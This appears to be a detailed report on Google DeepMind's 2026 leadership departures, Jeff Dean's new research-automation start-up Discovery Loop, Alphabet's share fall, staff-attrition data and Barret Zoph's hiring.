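The known facts about their origins support Google. Hassabis had been withdrawing for at least a year, whereas Dean said he had begun planning his company only five weeks before the announcement, according to *Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits* (2026). Dean's decision therefore cannot have started Hassabis's withdrawal. Hassabis's withdrawal could have influenced Dean, who may have seen Kavukcuoglu's growing authority over Gemini and thought about his own future, but nobody has published evidence of this.

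Google may have coordinated the two announcements even if the decisions behind them were separate. Pichai put both in one memo and called them "today's changes". Google was investing in Dean's company and so knew about it in advance, and it may have wanted to announce all the disruptive news in one day.

### The fall in Alphabet's shares

Reports of the fall in Alphabet's share price range from 4% to 5.4%, mainly because they refer to different times of day. The shares were down 5.4% at their low, shortly after noon in New York. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported a fall of around 5%, but her article appeared at 2:43 p.m., more than an hour before trading ended. The shares closed just over 4% down, which took more than $180 billion off Alphabet's market value, according to 刘 and 吕 (2026), in *诺奖得主卸任、AI元老出走，谷歌市值一日蒸发1800亿美元*.

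This fall was smaller than the one on 22 June, after Shazeer and John Jumper announced they were leaving. That was Alphabet's worst day since May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Loses Top AI Talent to Rivals*. The wider market fall may have added to the June loss, and by August investors already knew that Google was losing researchers, so the difference doesn't show that they valued those two men more highly than the four who left in August. Investors heard about Dean's group and Hassabis at almost the same time, so the August figure doesn't show how much of the loss was due to each.

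Commentators disagreed about whether the fall was justified. Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Cai that Google had plenty of talent but that losing these four would "leave a mark for some time". Martin Peers argued in The Information that the news did not mean much, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the laboratory and Dean was no longer so important to Gemini. His argument is convincing about Hassabis and plausible about Dean, but it does not account for Vinyals, who was also a Gemini co-lead and whose departure Pichai had not announced.

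## How Jeff Dean left, and what Discovery Loop is

On the morning of Wednesday 5 August, only about a dozen people at Google knew that Jeff Dean was leaving. At 8:30 a.m. he broke the news on a video call to 139 people he considered close colleagues. He recalled tears and many hearts and sad faces in the chat, where somebody joked about starting a crowdfunding page for him. Half an hour later he emailed a farewell note to Google staff and announced Discovery Loop to the public. He later showed a timetable of his last two days at Google during KDD 2026, a data-mining conference, and 量子位's *《置身谷内》！Jeff Dean上顶会自曝离职现场* (2026) reproduced it.

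Dean said in the note that he wanted colleagues to hear the news directly from him. He wrote that Sundar Pichai and Alphabet had supported the founders' decision, and that Google and Gemini were in a very strong position. Alphabet was investing in his company, which gave him some reason to be polite. In X posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), he added that he had watched Google grow from 25 people to more than 190,000.

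Dean's farewell gathering began at 2:30 p.m. in a Google café that normally holds about 300 people, and around 1,500 came. Afterwards he went to his usual yoga class and played in a league football match.

When Dean got home at 10:30 p.m., he had 400 messages in Google's internal chat. He would lose access to them the next day, so he answered them one by one until 2:30 a.m. Four hours later he woke to 250 more, and about 500 email replies to his note. At about 5:20 p.m. on Thursday 6 August he closed his work laptop and handed it in with his badge. In his timetable, he listed himself as "unemployed" at 11:59:59 that night and as chief executive of Discovery Loop one second later.

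The only account Dean is known to have lost is his work account, which lapsed routinely when he left. He kept his personal Gmail. Sharma (2026) reports in *A Google account ban just went viral* that the ban that went viral in late November 2026 involved a developer named Noah, whom Google had suspended by mistake.

### One turn of the loop

Researchers in most fields work in a cycle. They have an idea, test it with an experiment, study the result and use it to choose the next experiment. In *Our Investment in Discovery Loop*, Jacobs and Rosenberg, partners at Radical Ventures, one of the company's two lead investors, call this process sequential and slow because people carry it out by hand. Discovery Loop plans to build software that performs every step itself and runs thousands of experiments at once. In a talk on 25 July, while still at Google, Dean described the idea as an automated version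 of the scientific method, according to 凤凰网's *只失业了一秒钟！离开谷歌后，“AI教父”创业了* (2026).

The company is starting with machine-learning research. In a hypothetical cycle, the goal might be to make a small language model better at arithmetic without using more computing power to train it.

The software first reads the results of earlier experiments. It finds that the model fails mostly on long sums, and that arithmetic makes up only 2% of its training text. It then proposes raising that share and testing 4%, 8% and 16%.

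It then changes the training code, finds idle processors and trains a separate model on each new mixture, plus one on the old mixture for comparison. Training involves chance, so two models trained in the same way always differ slightly. The software therefore trains each version three times, for a total of 12 runs.

Next, the software gives all 12 models the same 500 sums. On average, the models trained on the old mixture get 61% right, and those trained on the new mixtures, with 2%, 8% and 16% arithmetic, get 66%, 70% and 71%. Models trained on the same mixture differ by two or three points, so the gain from 2% to 8% is probably real, while the difference between 8% and 16% may be luck. A second test shows that the models with 16% arithmetic have become worse at ordinary prose, so the software keeps 8%.

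The models may have improved because they saw more arithmetic, or because the added examples contained longer sums. To find out, the software can hold the share at 8%, vary the length of the sums and start another 12 runs. At some point it also has to try the change on a larger model, since what helps a small model does not always help a large one.

If each run takes three hours, one machine needs 36 hours to do all 12, while 12 machines finish in three. Running experiments side by side shortens the wait, and automating the steps between them saves researchers' time, but neither reduces the computing each experiment needs. A company that wants to run thousands at once therefore needs a great deal of computing power. It also needs people who know how to spread work over many machines, as Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat did at Google for more than two decades.

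Testing so many ideas also makes false discoveries more likely. If the software tries 1,000 useless changes and accepts any result that chance alone would produce one time in twenty, it will accept about 50 of them. It can eliminate most of these by repeating the apparent successes, but the repeats use some of the time and computing power meant for new ideas.

### Why machine learning comes first

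Machine learning is a convenient place to start because experiments run entirely on computers, and a program can often score the results within hours. A new drug or battery material has to be made and tested physically, which software cannot speed up nearly as much. Dean wrote in his launch announcement that the founders would be "our own first customers" and that the rapid feedback would help them build something good.

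A second advantage is that if the loop finds a better way to train models, the company can use it to train the models that run the loop, and these may then propose better experiments. This is called recursive self-improvement. Kumar (2026) wrote in *Four top Google AI researchers form new startup* that it would remove human iteration from the loop entirely.

The founders expect to need people for some time. Quoc Le, who is known for his work on automating the design of machine-learning systems, said in an interview that today's models are not very good at coming up with truly new ideas worth trying. *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业* (刘, 2026) reports that people and AI will propose the ideas together at first. In the arithmetic example, varying a percentage is easy to automate. Inventing a training method that nobody has thought of is much harder, and inventions such as the Transformer have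 mattered a great deal in AI.

After machine learning, the company plans to move on to chip design, biology, drug discovery and materials. Dean thinks the approach can help with parts of nearly all 14 of the US National Academy of Engineering's "Grand Challenges". *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists better medicines and cheaper solar energy among the later targets.

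Dean has also argued, at Stanford University, that future models could have close to doctoral-level knowledge of many fields at once, which no single researcher can manage. Such a model might connect a result in chemistry with a problem in chip design. But a laboratory would still have to test the connection, so progress in these fields may depend as much on faster physical experiments as on better models.

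### The founders' reasons for leaving

The Stanford event took place on Friday 7 August, the day after Dean handed in his badge. Someone asked him what he could do outside Google that he could not do inside it. Dean, who had once led about 4,400 people there, said that everyone in a small company can focus on one goal, without the other business and distractions of a large organisation. As 刘 reported, he did not criticise Google.

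He also pointed to cloud computing, which lets a small, well-funded team rent enough computers for large-scale machine-learning research. Only giants such as Google used to have that many. This explains why the founders were able to leave more than why they wanted to, but access to computing power had long been a strong reason for researchers to stay at Google, and Dean evidently thought that reason had weakened.

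Dean gave another reason in an interview with The New York Times, saying the founders "might make decisions" that were not necessarily in their company's narrow interest. Axios took him to mean that leaving Google, a public company, would give him more leeway to focus on scientific discoveries. Dean also told the Times that automating the loop would bring "both a higher quantity and a higher quality of experiments", as Kumar reported. The four founders said in a joint statement that AI's next frontier was "to begin making discoveries" instead of only answering questions.

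They also wanted to work with each other. Dean said the four had worked together for 14 to 30 years. Oriol Vinyals's farewell post gave much the same impression.

The founders do not blame Google in any of these explanations, but they have good reason to be tactful because Google is investing in them and supplying their computers. The remark about focus still implies a mild complaint. The founders probably had some freedom at Google, since some of their staff had been free to work on things other than Gemini. But Google could hardly have offered them a whole company devoted to one research idea.

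刘 wrote that Pichai had reportedly met Dean and the others several times to try to persuade them to stay. Dean said he was a little nervous about leaving but had confidence in the team that remained.

### A public benefit corporation

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware, meaning a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose. Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose. The directors must also report to shareholders on that purpose at least every two years. Dean says the company aims to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world much faster.

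The legal form fits his remark to The New York Times. If Discovery Loop published a method that it could have sold, for example, its directors could defend the decision by pointing to the charter. But the law would not require them to publish it. Only shareholders can sue a company for neglecting its purpose, and in an unlisted company they must together own at least 2% of the shares. The form would also allow Discovery Loop to list on a stock exchange later. Anthropic, which is also a public benefit corporation, competes hard for customers.

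Dean and his co-founders pitched their company to a handful of venture capital firms and chose Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures to lead the first funding round. Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Alphabet and Doerr Capital also invested. Doerr Capital belongs to John Doerr, an early investor in Google.

Jacobs called the four "perhaps the most pedigreed AI founding team ever". Vinod Khosla, the founder of Khosla Ventures, said that if the founders succeeded, their influence might match OpenAI's, according to 凤凰网. Both men had just invested in the company, which did not yet have staff, an office or a product, so they were judging the founders' records.

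### Google as investor, supplier and partner

Google, through Alphabet, is a founding investor in the company its researchers left to start, and had signed an agreement to provide it with cloud services by the time of the announcement, according to 虎嗅网's *谷歌AI人事大地震* (2026). The two companies will also collaborate on research, 凤凰网 reported. A Google spokesperson described the parting as amicable, according to 李's *谷歌AI部门大洗牌，首席科学家Jeff Dean离职* (2026).

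The investment recovers part of what Google lost. Alphabet's shares in Discovery Loop will become valuable if the company does, and the research partnership may give Google some access to the founders' ideas. Google had held no stake in Noam Shazeer's Character.AI, but it had one in Discovery Loop from the beginning. However, the stake does not in itself entitle Google to buy the company or direct its research, and the founders no longer work on Gemini. Discovery Loop is also developing its own models, so it may compete with Google for researchers and eventually for customers.

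The cloud agreement brings in revenue, although some of it will be Alphabet's own investment coming back. It also leaves fewer processors for Gemini and other customers, and Pichai had told investors in July that Google could not meet all the demand for its computing power. The amounts are small by Google's standards. If the start-up spent all of the $1.2 billion it eventually raised on Google's cloud in a single year, it would pay about $300 million a quarter, compared with the $24.8 billion Google Cloud took in during the second quarter of 2026.

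### Funding and hiring up to December

Dean wrote on 5 August that he expected to close the funding round within a few weeks. Business Insider reported that month that the company was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion. On 2 December, *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion and that investors had offered more than it wanted to take.

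The company did not disclose its final valuation. If it was still about $10 billion, the new investors received between 11% and 12% of the shares, depending on whether the $10 billion included their money. The founders and staff would then own most of the rest. Dean gave only a total for the round, so how much Alphabet contributed is unknown.

More than 200 individuals also invested, including the neural-network pioneers Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton and the Nobel Prize-winning biochemist Jennifer Doudna. Two others have close ties to Google: John Hennessy, who became chair of Alphabet in 2018, and Vint Cerf, a designer of the internet's basic protocols who joined Google in 2005. Vinyals has joined LeCun's new venture fund, according to Stanciuc.

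A seed round is a company's first substantial fundraising. Seed rounds used to be small, and billion-dollar ones are still unusual, but Discovery Loop's was not the only one in 2026. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March. Recursive Superintelligence is a closer rival because it also aims to automate AI research. Its founders include Yuandong Tian, formerly a research director at Meta. It raised $650 million in May at a valuation of $4.65 billion, 凤凰网 reported. If the reported $10 billion figure is correct, investors valued Discovery Loop at more than twice as much before it had hired anyone.

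The founders began hiring immediately. Thousands of people applied within a day of the launch, and the founders held more than 400 interviews in person, mostly in a café, before they had an office. Dean looked at six possible offices in 80 minutes on the afternoon of his Stanford talk. By December the team in Palo Alto, California, had 43 members.

Dean did not name any of the 39 people who had joined the four founders, or say how many came from Google. Even if all of them did, the group would be only slightly larger than the one that came to Google with Shazeer in 2024. Dean wrote that three members of the team hold the ACM Prize in Computing, a major award for early- and mid-career researchers. Two of the three are presumably Dean and Ghemawat, since the Association for Computing Machinery honoured them jointly in 2012, according to 华尔街见闻's *Jeff Dean 27年Google生涯落幕，携三位顶尖科学家离职创业，Kavukcuoglu接棒Gemini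 4*.

The team began by building its own tools, which match the loop's steps fairly closely. One program lets AI agents and people write and change code together, and another keeps a record of every change. A scheduler sets when and where each experiment runs, and a shared file system stores data across many machines. Dean wrote that the company could now use the results of its experiments to improve its systems automatically.

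By December the company had run more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which agents tried to improve its models and infrastructure, or about 42 a day since the launch. Dean did not say how many experiments a loop contains or how many loops produced an improvement, so the figure shows that the system works but not how well. He also wrote that productivity per person was at least ten times what the team's members had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics" that he did not name. Nobody can check the factor of ten without knowing what he measured, though a new team of experienced people with ample computing power and no old software to maintain could well be unusually fast.

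Discovery Loop had begun to share early results with a small group of companies. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports TechCrunch's observation that Dean gave few details of what the company intends to sell.

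## August 2026: was it an exodus, and what caused it?

Commentators disagreed throughout August about how much Google had lost, and the more pessimistic called the departures an exodus. The Week's *Google* (2026), a digest of articles from three other outlets, was subtitled "An exodus of AI talent", although only one of the three articles was mainly about people leaving. In that article, Cade Metz of The New York Times wrote that plentiful venture funding and the chance to run his own company had lured Jeff Dean away, as they had many prominent AI researchers. Parmy Olson of Bloomberg focused on Demis Hassabis and reported that people close to the London laboratory suspected a falling-out among Google's leaders. Arjun Kharpal of CNBC thought the reshuffle meant more effort to make money from AI and less ambitious research.

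Former Google researchers were blunter. Peter J. Liu wrote on X that "more talent will be leaving" and later deleted the post. Rohan Anil, once a distinguished engineer at Google, wrote that "it's so over", according to Axios.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that specialises in AI chips and data centres, made the most detailed case. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) described the August departures as the latest in a long series. They wrote that most of Gemini's best reinforcement learning researchers had recently left, that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, and that its odds of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". Odds of zero were hard to justify for a company with Google's money and chips. The claim about reinforcement learning is harder to dismiss, because it matters a great deal for coding, Google's weak point.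 However, the only departed researchers they named were Noam Shazeer and John Jumper.

They also considered whether new leaders might do better by starting fresh. They thought not, because they blamed Google's slow and timid culture more than any individual. If they are right about the culture, the departures were a result of Google's trouble rather than its main cause.

Martin Peers, however, argued in The Information that little had changed, since Koray Kavukcuoglu already ran the laboratory and Hassabis would remain its public face. Google answered that talent moves regularly between technology companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) gives good evidence for this. Lilian Weng had just become the fourth co-founder to leave Thinking Machines within a year. Meta had lost several of its expensive recruits soon after hiring them, and in 2025 it had hired away the chief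 executive of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

### The loss of senior people

The word "exodus" fits the top of the Gemini team. All three of its technical co-leads, Shazeer, Dean and Oriol Vinyals, announced their departures within seven weeks. Axios explained in June that such people are hard to replace because they know which ideas are worth pursuing, have run enormous experiments, and can recruit other sought-after scientists.

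The list is longer if it includes earlier departures. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, Nolan (2026) included David Silver, Wojciech Czarnecki and Lasse Espeholt, as well as Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, who left to found Reflection AI in 2024. Kan and colleagues added the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding product, who had spent nine years at Google and DeepMind before he moved in July 2024. But these departures are spread over more than two years, and any large, famous laboratory would have such a list in time. Finding out whether people were leaving unusually fast also requires counting those who joined and those who stayed.

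### The rate at which staff leave

Zeki Data, a British data company, supplied some of these numbers for Nolan's 27 August article. The company used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. It left out managers and executives, so its figures probably exclude Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer. The figures are a guide to what the rest of the staff were doing.

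SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks more than 650 million professionals, made an earlier comparison. Fortune (2025) reported the retention rates SignalFire found for people each company had hired in the previous two years.

| | Growth in research and engineering staff, per year since 2022 (Zeki) | Hires for each departure (Zeki) | Recent hires retained, 2025 (SignalFire) |
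|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 27% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 78% |
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 (2025) | 80% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 (2025) | 67% |
| Meta | Not given | 3 (2025) | 64% |

Google DeepMind was therefore still growing in August 2026, with about two people arriving for each one who left, down from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. The 2023 ratio may exaggerate the fall, because Google merged its Brain team into DeepMind that April and Zeki may have counted Brain's staff as arrivals. The comparison with rivals is also uneven, since their ratios cover all of 2025 and Google DeepMind's covers about half of one quarter in 2026.

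A falling ratio of hires to departures doesn't necessarily mean that people are more likely to leave. Suppose a laboratory of 1,000 people loses 100 a year. Its ratio is 12 to 1 if it hires 1,200 people that year, but only 2 to 1 if it hires 200. Slower hiring could explain some of the decline in Google DeepMind's ratio.

SignalFire's figures are closer to a measure of how likely people are to leave. In 2025 Google DeepMind kept nearly as large a share of its recent hires as Anthropic did, and a clearly larger share than OpenAI or Meta. Nobody has published the same measure for 2026. Google said in July that it was losing a smaller share of its AI staff than a year earlier. Zeki's ratio doesn't contradict Google's claim, because the ratio also depends on hiring and covers a later quarter, but no outside figure confirms the claim.

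The data on where people went are worse for Google. Nolan reported that 60% of the researchers and engineers who left in the 12 months to August 2026 joined three competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The movement to Anthropic began well before the late models of 2026. SignalFire found in 2025 that almost 11 engineers went from DeepMind to Anthropic for each one who went the other way. Some of that imbalance arose because Anthropic was small and had few people to lose, but OpenAI lost fewer engineers to Anthropic for each one it gained, at 8 to 1.

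Google's share of research and engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East also fell, from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki found no steeper drop for a major laboratory in any region. The French company Mistral AI and Anthropic gained the most. For Google to have hired as many people as before, total hiring in the region would have had to grow to about 2.6 times its earlier level. Zeki found that hiring across the sector grew by 23% a year, which would bring it to about 1.9 times its earlier level in three years. If hiring in the region grew at that rate, Google DeepMind hired fewer people there than it used to.

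Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in large language models, because 19.2% of leavers specialised in language or multimodal models and only 15.6% of joiners did. But two people arrived for each one who left, so the laboratory would have lost about 19 specialists and gained about 31 for every 100 departures. It probably had more of them at the end of the year than at the start, though the new ones may have been less experienced.

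The AlphaFold team shrank more clearly. According to Zeki, 13 of the AlphaFold2 paper's 29 named authors have left, an average loss of about 11% a year since the paper appeared in 2021. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* cited a lower Financial Times figure of almost a quarter. The newspaper probably counted authors across several AlphaFold papers. Google DeepMind confirmed that it had moved most of the researchers to other work, including Gemini, enzyme design and nuclear fusion. According to Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*, AlphaFold had largely accomplished its task and researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work. Breaking up a team whose project has succeeded is fairly normal, although that doesn't explain why Jumper and two of his colleagues all chose Anthropic.

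"Exodus" fairly describes what happened to Gemini's technical leadership, but it is misleading for the laboratory as a whole, where more researchers were still arriving than leaving.

### Who gave which explanation

Most of the explanations for the departures come from anonymous employees. Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former one for her article of 10 August, and to three current and two former ones for the article with Zeki's data. Some of them may be the same people, so she had between five and nine sources. The claim about military work comes from Axios' reporting in July.

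| Proposed cause | Anonymous sources | Google's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Google neglected coding in 2025 | Three engineers | It needs to improve at coding and agents, and its teams are focused on that |
| Rivals offered more money or pre-IPO equity | All five to nine | Talent moves regularly between technology companies |
| Long hours caused burnout | One engineer | AI is intensely competitive, and researchers have publicly said they are excited about their work |
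| Hassabis was absent | One engineer and one former employee | He is often in the London office and regularly visits Mountain View |
| Power moved from London to Mountain View | Three engineers | It did not, and London remains central |
| Products displaced open-ended research | Several, of whom Nolan quotes one former engineer | It remains committed to publishing research (a statement from 2025) |
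| Investors offered money to founders | None | It supported Dean's company and invested in it |
| Staff objected to military work | An unstated number | It disputes that many people left for this reason |

### Coding and the late models

The three engineers who mentioned coding were explaining why Gemini 3.5 Pro was late. One of them told Nolan that the problem began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals were getting ahead on coding and agents. The engineer said that Google took several months to notice, and that catching up then became "political". By August 2026 Google was about six months behind the frontier in coding, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌AI人事地震内幕* (2026), which relayed reporting by Semafor.

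Google hadn't ignored coding altogether. In July 2025 it made a deal for Windsurf, a coding start-up, to build its own coding agent, and that November Gemini 3 was only slightly behind its rivals at repairing software. The engineer's account is most convincing as a claim about priorities. Google treated coding as one skill among many, but coding turned out to be the basis of other products. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, organises files and drafts documents for people who cannot program, using the same technology as the company's coding agent.

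Google's structure may have slowed its recovery. Anthropic and OpenAI each develop their models and sell them to businesses within a fairly unified organisation, so complaints from customers' programmers reach the people who train the models. *谷歌AI人事动荡* (划重点KeyPoints, 2026) pointed out that at Google, the laboratory trains Gemini and makes the developer tools, while Google Cloud deals with most business customers and holds much of the information about how they work. This is an outside commentator's inference, but it would help explain why a company with so many customers struggled with coding agents in particular.

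DeepMind also had to compete with the rest of Google for computing power. In December 2025 Google set up a committee of the finance chief and the heads of Google Cloud, DeepMind, and search and advertising to allocate it. 划重点KeyPoints, relaying The Information, wrote that researchers had to spend most of their time on one main project, which received a fixed amount of computing power. A team that used up its share might borrow from another in return for help or future favours.

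Google Cloud was meanwhile supplying Gemini's competitors. Kan and colleagues estimated that Anthropic was buying more than 20% of the AI chips Google would ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027, in addition to those it rented. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had said that selling to rivals was a natural consequence of being a "platform company". Nobody outside Google knows whether more chips would have made Gemini 3.5 Pro ready sooner. Google had thrown away versions of it because they improved too little, which suggests that training quality was at least as big a problem as a shortage of chips.

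Kan and colleagues also wrote that Google had quietly cancelled the model. Three days later, Nolan quoted a Google spokesperson saying the model was still in testing.

Shazeer's departure can't have been the original cause of the delay, because he announced it in mid-June and Google had been worried enough about coding to form a strike team by April. Earlier losses of reinforcement learning researchers could have contributed. There is better evidence that the delay influenced departures, since everyone Nolan interviewed for the 10 August article said that having to catch up twice in less than five years had hurt morale.

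### Offers from rivals and investors

Nolan's sources agreed that money drew people away, but they described more than one kind. Anthropic and OpenAI could offer shares before a stock market listing, which Google could not easily match, according to The Next Web (2026). Meta has been listed for years and still attracted more of the laboratory's leavers than OpenAI did, so its advantage must have been something else, most obviously the size of its offers. Nolan's sources said Meta and Microsoft were recruiting aggressively with large amounts of cash.

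Some researchers also felt they had to act soon because they worried that AI would automate much of their work and make their skills less valuable, Axios reported. One source told Axios that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was concerned about people joining for the money and not the mission. This is quite strong evidence that money matters, because Anthropic would presumably prefer to believe that its recruits join for the mission.

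Money is a weaker explanation for the two best-known people who joined rivals. Kahn pointed out that Shazeer probably made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Character.AI deal. Kahn had interviewed Jumper many times over four years and didn't think he was mainly interested in money. He concluded that Jumper must have seen a better scientific opportunity at Anthropic, and called that "much worse news" for Google. This is Kahn's impression, and Jumper has not explained his move. Kahn also acknowledged that a stock market listing could give people who were already rich a fortune that would last for generations.

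Venture money is an explanation that fits a different group of departures: Dean, Vinyals, Sanjay Ghemawat and Quoc Le, and before them Silver. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Kan and colleagues saw a "playbook" in which researchers leave Google, raise billions from investors that include Google's own venture arm, and spend much of the money on Google's cloud. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that an unusual number of people were starting companies and taking friends with them. Dean and his colleagues said they wanted to concentrate on one idea, but they could not have done so on this scale without investors to pay for the computers.

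### Long hours and an absent chief executive

The engineer who complained of burnout had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and thought that constant pressure eventually stopped being effective. The hours are believable, since Sergey Brin had recommended them in 2025 and, according to Cai, was again trying to motivate staff around the time of the reshuffle. But no well-known person who left has cited long hours as a reason, and people who want rest are unlikely to look for it at a start-up. When Weng left Thinking Machines, she said that being a co-founder was harming her health.

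The complaints about Hassabis came from two people. The same engineer told Nolan that Brin was "incredibly hands-on" but that Hassabis never seemed to walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. A former employee called Hassabis "known but not seen". Sen (2026), in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind*, contrasted this with a January interview in which Hassabis joked about loving to manage "high-maintenance geniuses".

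Google's reply that he was often in the London office does not contradict the engineer's account, since he could have been in another part of the building. He had gradually been handing Gemini over to Kavukcuoglu, so he had less reason to spend time with its engineers. His distance may have discouraged some of them, but it does not explain the AlphaFold researchers' departures well, because they worked on the kind of science he cared about most.

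Olson's report of a falling-out is harder to assess because she described a suspicion, not an event. 新智元's *诺奖得主Hassabis，也要走了* (2026) repeated a rumour from the news site Pathfounders that Hassabis had meant to leave with Dean, and that Google persuaded him to stay on as chair for up to a year so that its shares would not collapse. No second source has confirmed this.

### London and Mountain View

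In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), three engineers said the reshuffle moved power from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. One called it a "small step" in a trend already under way. Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. The article also reports that engineers worried about losing the "firewall" that had kept the laboratory somewhat separate from its parent.

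Google answered that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the laboratory would keep its research autonomy. Hassabis's memo mentioned a new London building, Platform 37, where work on Gemini would continue. These assurances mostly concern where people work, but the engineers were talking about who makes the decisions. They are right on that point, because the head of the laboratory now works in California and answers only to Sundar Pichai, who works there too.

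The shift had been going on for years. 新智元 says that DeepMind's leaders tried until 2021 to win back their independence. They drew up a $5 billion plan, and the investor Reid Hoffman promised $1 billion towards it. The new board would have had three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Google refused because AI had become too important to its search and cloud businesses. Two years later it merged DeepMind with Brain, which was in California.

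Jumper, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, whom Nolan counts among the London staff, may have disliked being managed from California. But Anthropic also has its headquarters there, so if they objected to the change at all, they more likely minded losing a separate scientific laboratory than having managers in California. Dean already worked in California, so the move can hardly explain his departure. Zeki's European figures don't settle the matter either, because the laboratory's share of hiring would have fallen whether Google was shifting jobs to California or losing candidates to Mistral and Anthropic.

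### Research and revenue

A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research laboratory, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". The change also affected publishing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the laboratory had introduced stricter internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some generative AI papers, to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's researchers suggested that these restrictions had made the laboratory less attractive to scientists, who build their reputations by publishing. The timing fits that explanation, but Anthropic and Meta were making large offers in the same period, and the effects of the restrictions and the offers cannot be separated in Zeki's data.

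Kahn also found a sense that science was less of a priority than before ChatGPT. The laboratory had not abandoned it, and according to Zeki was gaining people in fields including machine learning for science and robotics. The explanation still fits Jumper and his AlphaFold colleagues better than anyone else who left, because Google had broken up their project and Anthropic was expanding in biology.

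The pressure may increase, as Pichai told investors in July that nearly monthly releases were part of the plan for Gemini 4. 划重点KeyPoints argued that such a schedule favours small improvements that raise test scores and leaves little time for the exploration that produces breakthroughs. It also suggested that Dean's group could have pursued its idea inside Google, but with little room to do so.

Other people made nearly the opposite complaint, that Google was too slow to turn research into products. Current and former employees routinely described it to Kahn as bureaucratic and averse to risk. Alphabet's defenders reply that a company with billions of users and large profits cannot take the risks a start-up can. The complaint about slowness fits Shazeer much better than the one about lost research freedom. He left Google in 2021 because it would not release his chatbot, and Kahn wrote that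 he is thought to have written an anonymous memo from that time criticising its bureaucracy. It would be odd if he left in 2026 because Google had become too interested in products, though he may have found it as slow as before.

### Military work

Objections to military work are the best-documented motive, but they apply to the fewest people. Alex Turner and René Mayrhofer publicly gave the Pentagon agreement as their reason for leaving, and neither was a leader of Gemini. Metz mentioned that Dean was one of the few Silicon Valley executives to criticise the US government's immigration policy while Google was working more closely with the Trump administration. Dean had also backed Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon. He may well have been uncomfortable, but he has not given politics as a reason for leaving.

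People's destinations don't suggest a large protest. OpenAI had signed a similar agreement, so Shazeer did not avoid military work by going there. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, which may have made it more attractive to some, but researchers were already leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic in 2025, before the agreement existed.

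## Late August 2026: Barret Zoph and the effort to rebuild the team

Google's most prominent hire of the month, Barret Zoph, came three weeks after Jeff Dean's group left. Zoph, a researcher at Google Brain until 2022, announced on Wednesday 26 August that he was joining Google DeepMind as vice president of research (Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat, *Thinking Machines Lab co-founder Barret Zoph joins Google*, 2026). Google spokesperson Thomas Schoenfelder said the company looked forward to Zoph bringing his expertise in reinforcement learning and post-training to the Gemini team (IT之家, *OpenAI前研究员巴雷特·佐夫重返谷歌，助力Gemini研发*, 2026).

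The Next Web's *Barret Zoph is going back to Google* complained that nobody had named his team or said what he would work on. Schoenfelder's statement outlined both but left open whether Zoph would run all of Gemini's post-training and how many people would report to him. The article interpreted the hire as an attempt to keep the research side intact while the rest of the laboratory shifted towards products. That seems wrong, because post-training is the part of model development closest to the product.

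### Zoph's career

Several reports confused the timeline of Zoph's career. IT之家 wrote that he left Google in September 2024, but he left OpenAI that month. Bueno Rebolledo and Bhat wrote that he came from the post of vice president of research at OpenAI, but he held that post during his first period there and worked in sales during his second.

| Period | Employer | Work |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to August 2022 | Google Brain | Resident, then research scientist |
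| August 2022 to September 2024 | OpenAI | Ran the post-training team and became vice president of research |
| Late 2024 to January 2026 | Thinking Machines Lab | Co-founder and technology chief |
| January to June 2026 | OpenAI | Head of enterprise sales |
| From August 2026 | Google DeepMind | Vice president of research |

Zoph joined Google Brain through its residency, a programme that trained newcomers in machine-learning research. There he and Quoc Le wrote *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, a 2016 paper on using one neural network to design others. The first network, called the controller, specified the details of a design, such as the number and size of the filters in each layer. A computer then trained a network with that design and measured its accuracy on images the network had not seen. The controller was trained with this accuracy as its score, which made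 it more likely to produce designs like the successful ones. It tried 12,800 designs, using 800 processors at once, and the best was about as accurate as the leading human designs of the time. Le's new company, Discovery Loop, is trying to automate far more of the research process using the same basic cycle of proposing, testing and scoring.

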